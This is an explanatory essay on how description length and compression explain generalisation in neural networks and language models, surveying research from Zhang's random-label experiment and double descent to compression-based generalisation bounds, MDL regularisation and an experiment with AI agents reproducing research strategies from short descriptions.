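In another test, the researchers planted six kinds of shortcut, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer during training. When they broke the link between the shortcut and the answer, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the shortcut's answer in 70–99% of cases. The recursive model's accuracy stayed between 86% and 99.7%.

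These results are good evidence that the networks learned shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they did so because of description length, since ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest rule. The recursive model's designers also knew which parts of the text were irrelevant and hid them from it, an advantage that a learner may not have elsewhere.

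## Neural networks with more parameters than data

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Networks of the same kind classified new photographs well when trained on the real labels. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how this result came to be seen as contradicting what researchers knew about generalisation.

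A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step to reduce the errors on the sample. Many image networks have millions of weights, but CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images.

Zhang's experiment shows that capacity bounds are useless for such networks. If a network can fit any labels on m photographs, its VC dimension is at least m. If the bound's constant c is 1, the bound then allows a gap of at least 100 percentage points between training error and true risk.

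The theorem behind the bound is correct. With random labels in ten classes, the networks had no training errors and a true risk of 90%, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low true risk for every possible source. A guarantee for real photographs has to use something that differs between real and random labels. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test of whether a measure can explain generalisation. A measure fails if it comes out the same for real and random labels. VC dimension fails because it describes the whole class of networks, whatever labels they were trained on.

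### Test error that falls twice

As a network gets larger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises as the network begins to overfit, as the older theory would suggest. A second surprise is that the error can fall again as the network grows beyond the size needed to fit the sample perfectly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this "double descent" in 2019, though Wilson traces it to at least 1989. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and others that found error curves with any number of peaks.

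Double descent also occurs in linear regression. Suppose a learner fits 100 measurements of pure noise, with variance 1, using a weighted sum of k features that are themselves random numbers. With fewer than 100 features, it picks the weights with the smallest squared error. With more than 100, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The best prediction for a new case is zero, so any other prediction adds error. The average added error is k/(99 − k) below 99 features and 100/(k − 101) above 101.

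| Features | Added squared error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Near 100 features, the learner has almost no choice of weights and needs very large ones to match the noise. With 10,000 features, it can match the same noise with tiny weights that hardly affect new predictions. Matching noise with little effect on new predictions is called benign overfitting.

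In the last row, the preference for small weights would also shrink a real signal to about 1% of its size. Overfitting is therefore benign only if the features that carry the signal are much stronger than the rest, a condition that Peter Bartlett and colleagues analysed for linear regression in 2020.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory, because the number of parameters was never the right measure of complexity. The Occam bound and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how many bits it takes to describe the trained network, and a network with millions of weights can have a short description. To apply the Occam bound, one can compress the network's file and use the compressed size as L.

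This measure passes Zhang's test. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contain 50,000 × log2 10, or about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them almost never has a shorter description than that, so the Occam bound on its error is at least 230%, which guarantees nothing. A network that reproduces the real labels can have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

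Such a guarantee applies to the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it may not hold for the original, because the two networks' predictions can differ.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 incurs a penalty of 2 for x and 1,024 for x^10. The fitted polynomial is almost straight when the data lie on a straight line, but it still passes through every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it penalises complicated curves without ruling them out. In an experiment with three different true curves, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15 at every sample size.

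The polynomial has an explicit penalty, but networks often generalise well without one, so something else must favour networks with short descriptions. One possible explanation is that these networks occupy more of the space of possible weights. If small changes to the weights barely affect the predictions, a sender can round the weights coarsely and save bits. Such weights lie in large "flat" regions, so training is likely to end up in one. Wilson reports that these regions' share of the space grows as networks get larger. In a 2022 experiment, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

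I think Wilson is right that older theorems cover these cases, in the sense that they give a valid guarantee for a network that fits the data well and compresses well. They don't predict that training will find such a network. Wilson calls larger networks' stronger bias towards compressible solutions an open question.

### Encoding labels while learning them

The compressed size of a network's file can greatly exceed the network's description length. A network with a billion weights trained on only three photographs would contain very little information from them, but its file would still be enormous. A prequential code avoids describing the weights.

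Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 1,600 photographs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first block of labels without using the network. Both then train their networks on that block, and the sender uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next block. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The figures below are invented.

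| Labels in the block | Labels the network has trained on | Average bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.8 | 360 |
| 400 | 400 | 1.2 | 480 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.8 | 640 |

The message takes 2,062 bits, compared with 5,315 for the labels sent without a network. Without receiving any weights, the receiver can train on all 1,600 labels and obtain exactly the sender's final network.

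Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied this code to deep networks in 2018 and found that it compressed the labels and the network together effectively. They argued that the message must contain a description of the network somewhere. If the final network needs only 32 bits to encode the labels it trained on, the remaining 2,030 bits are the code's regret. One can take this regret as an estimate of the network's description length, so that a network counts as simple if it learns quickly.

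Language models minimise a code length of this kind during training. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that reads a series of solved examples and predicts each answer from the examples before it. Its total loss is a prequential code length, but the network learns from the earlier examples by reading them, without changing its weights. Training on many different tasks reduces the average code length, which favours networks that can learn a new task from few examples.

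On artificial tasks such as fitting lines and breaking codes, networks trained this way generalised far better than learners that only minimised training error. The networks also tended to underfit, and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of task. The code length leaves out the bits needed to describe the network, so the argument depends on spreading those bits over many tasks.

### Does regret predict generalisation?

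Yang and colleagues tested whether a network's regret tracks its generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on new cases and on the sample. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks differed in depth, random starting point and several training settings. The researchers divided each training set into 40 blocks of increasing size.

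On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification error. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. The best alternative measure, which also uses the network's internal representations, reached 0.84 and 0.72.

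The correlation on CIFAR-100 was similarly strong, except for three networks with negative regret. These were small, had a heavy penalty on their weights, and got less than a quarter of their training labels right. They underfitted so badly that the final network encoded the labels worse than the networks from earlier stages had. A description length can't be negative, so regret isn't a description length in such cases.

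Part of the correlation between regret and the generalisation gap comes from how the two are defined, and would appear even if description length had nothing to do with generalisation. The prequential code tests each network on labels it hasn't yet trained on, so the regret per label is the average loss on new labels during training, minus the final network's loss on the sample. The generalisation gap is the final network's loss on new cases, minus the same loss on the sample.

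Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on error that includes regret, but it can't guarantee anything for a network that fits its sample perfectly. The proof extends the PAC-MDL bound and uses a message that must identify which examples were in the training set. With m training and m test examples, there are nearly 2^(2m) ways to split them, so identifying the training set takes almost 2 bits per training example.

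In the version for randomised training, the limit q on the error rate over both sets together then satisfies

−ln(1 − q) = (1/m) × ln(number of possible splits) + (terms for regret and confidence).

For large m, the splits alone contribute 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which allows an error rate of 75%. But a network with no training errors can't exceed 50%, even if it gets every test example wrong. Changing the sizes of the two sets doesn't help, because with n test examples the splits alone always allow an error rate of at least n/(m + n), the highest such a network can have. The version for deterministic training has the same problem. The support for regret as a measure of generalisation is therefore correlational.

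### Leaving out what was only memorised

Regret measures everything a network stores, including accidental details of the sample. If all 1,600 labels in the example were random, the network would predict each new block no better than chance, and the message would take at least 5,315 bits. After memorising the labels, the final network could encode them in almost no bits, so the regret would be about 5,315 bits.

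*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead defines excess description length as the prequential code length minus the number of bits the final network would need for the same number of new labels. If the network in the example needs 0.6 bits per new label, the excess is 2,062 − 960 = 1,102 bits. With random labels, the final network needs at least 3.32 bits per new label, so the excess is about zero. It can be negative if the network has memorised the sample and become overconfident about new cases.

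Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, may teach the model something new or bring out an ability it already had. Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish these two effects. One surprising example can be enough to bring out an existing ability. If a model has 1,024 equally plausible rules and only one of them predicts "yes", then a "yes" settles which rule is right and carries 10 bits, although a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. If the model has to learn many separate facts before it can generalise, the excess per example first rises and then falls as the examples become redundant. The paper supports these patterns only with theorems and toy models.

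### Guarantees for language models

Large language models usually have fewer parameters than tokens of training text. Training uses computing power most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. But tokens within a document depend on one another, and counting only whole documents as independent examples, the models have hundreds of times more parameters than examples. Earlier researchers obtained generalisation guarantees for whole documents only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which ruined the models' performance.

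*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead puts an upper limit on the average loss when the next token is new but the text before it is the same as in training. Quantisation, which stores each weight with only a few bits, shortens the model's description. In the worked example, a model with 3 bits per weight has a training loss of about 2.9 bits per token, and the upper limit is about 2.6 bits higher. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits per token. The guarantee improves as models and data grow together, because larger models lose less accuracy when quantised and their loss varies less from token to token. However, it doesn't cover new documents, where the preceding text would also be new.

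A quantised file still grows with the number of weights, however little they have learned. A prequential code grows with the amount of text, including unpredictable details that the model can't learn. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid both costs by describing a "student" model that learns from text it generates itself:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
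2. A "teacher" model, which has trained on real text, selects one batch in such a way that the selected batches have the probabilities the teacher would give them.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the selected batch. The receiver regenerates it, and both train their copies of the student on it.

The average number of bits is close to the divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the student gives "John" and "Mary" equal probability, while the teacher gives "John" three times the probability of "Mary". Ordinary coding takes about 0.81 bits per name to send names drawn from the teacher's distribution. This method takes about 0.19 bits per name for a long batch, and almost none if the two models give the same probabilities.

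Qiu and colleagues described efficiently trained language models in about 1 bit per parameter, and obtained the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. In Finzi's example, going from 3 bits to 1 bit per parameter would cut the largest part of the added loss by two thirds. Among models with the same loss, those with more parameters had shorter descriptions.

These guarantees apply to the student, which closely follows the teacher but isn't the same model. In practice nobody sends the message, because finding a suitable batch could take an enormous number of candidates, so the researchers calculate its length instead. They also describe regret as a non-rigorous estimate of a network's size, because the difference between two code lengths isn't a message from which anyone could rebuild the network.

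Guarantees for fine-tuned models can be easier to obtain, because the original model can count as part of the code fixed beforehand, so only the change to its weights needs describing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives guarantees by compressing the small add-on networks that adapt a language model to judging.

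### Which features a network learns first

A bound can certify a network after training, but predicting what the network will learn would be more useful. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-part code to make this prediction. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determines the answer, but its colour is also a clue during training, and so is a small watermark. Colour is easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark can be very informative, but using it means memorising many arbitrary patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three rules have these code lengths for N images:

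| Rule | Total bits | Shortest when N is |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 200 + 0.60N | below 4,000 |
| Shape | 2,000 + 0.15N | between 4,000 and 180,000 |
| Watermark | 20,000 + 0.05N | above 180,000 |

A learner that minimises description length would use colour at first, shape after 4,000 images and the watermark after 180,000. If colours and watermarks later stopped matching the answers, only the shape rule would still work, so more training data would help at first but eventually do harm.

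Marty and colleagues studied the two switches separately. They estimated each rule's length from the regret of networks trained on images in which only one feature was informative. They then trained ordinary networks on samples of different sizes and measured how much accuracy each lost when they shuffled one feature. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all their settings. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually.

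This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between regret and the generalisation gap, because the two-part code predicted where a change would happen. But the rule lengths come from how quickly similar networks learn each feature. The experiment therefore shows that networks trade speed of learning against accuracy much as a two-part code trades rule length against accuracy. It leaves open whether the features networks learn first would be short in an independently chosen code. It also covers only one artificial task, with features that are easy to separate.

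### Training networks to have short descriptions

Ordinary training minimises loss, sometimes with a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Neither measures description length, because a small weight can take many digits to write. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode it. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which takes few bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes more. The researchers also add the bits for the network's units and connections and the bits for the data.

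The experiments started from "golden" networks that already solved each of six small artificial languages. A search program then modified these networks at random and kept the versions with better scores. The table shows how far the final network's loss on test strings was above the best possible loss.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
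| The same with a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.)

Without the MDL penalty, the search usually moved away from the correct solution, and in 16 of 18 cases the final network under-generalised by giving zero probability to a correct next symbol somewhere in the test strings. With the penalty, this happened only once, on the fragment of English. The penalty also led to smaller networks. For nested sums, the description shrank from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy.

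*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier study of the language of a's and b's, shows why ordinary training can miss a perfect solution. The best trained network had almost the same ordinary loss as the perfect "golden" network, but its accuracy was only 77%. Training it longer lowered the loss slightly, but accuracy fell to 65%. The golden network did better under the MDL objective, scoring about 3,900 bits compared with about 5,900 for the trained one.

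These experiments support MDL as a criterion, but they provide little evidence about whether a learner could find the golden networks by itself, since the search began with them. The bit count also changes in jumps, so standard training methods, which follow the slope of the loss, can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for a smooth approximation. Each of their searches took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, on problems far smaller than those modern networks handle.

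### Research strategies in 32 tokens

Researchers can also overfit. They often test hundreds of designs on the same benchmark and keep the best, so the winner's score could be due to accidents of that benchmark. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. One proposed explanation is that successful designs have short descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions for one to succeed by luck.

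In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this explanation with AI agents, which have the advantage that a fresh agent remembers nothing of an earlier run. All the agents used Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. An "explorer" tried many ways to train a model and saw each one's score on a validation set. A "compressor" then described the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" received only this description and the training data, and tried to match the explorer's result.

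The researchers used eight datasets for tasks such as image recognition, language modelling and predictions from census data. They tested 41 strategies, each of which had set a new best score for its explorer. Given a 32-token description of the strategy, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it for 38 of the 41. One explorer developed a language model with about 30 non-standard choices, and reproducers could match its performance with a 16-token description but not with an 8-token one. Without any description, reproducers did only as well as an explorer's first attempt.

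In a second experiment, explorers learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, they did as well as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. If the search stops after at most 50 models and seven improvements, the validation set can affect the final model only through about 14 million possible sequences of answers, or 24 bits. For the five classification datasets, this limit guaranteed with 95% confidence that validation accuracy was within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of true accuracy, depending on the dataset. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on separate test data by at most 1.9 points.

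The formal guarantee for the 32-token descriptions is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a difference of 20 percentage points. The compressor wrote in dense technical shorthand and used far fewer descriptions than the formula allows for, but nobody has yet devised a suitable code for them. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

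As a control, the researchers tried to cause overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate test data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match any of these 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce detected every overfitted result, with a false alarm rate of 9%.

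The control is less demanding than it looks from these numbers. Explorers often overfitted by training on the validation examples, which the reproducers didn't have, so the reproducers couldn't have copied the method even from a very long description. A harder test would use explorers that overfitted only by choosing among many legitimate attempts.

The descriptions are also short only for a reader with extensive knowledge of machine learning. This is legitimate if that knowledge was fixed before anyone drew the validation set. But the benchmarks are public, so Claude's training data may have included some of their data. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since very short descriptions failed and explorers improved only gradually. They recommend repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training ended.
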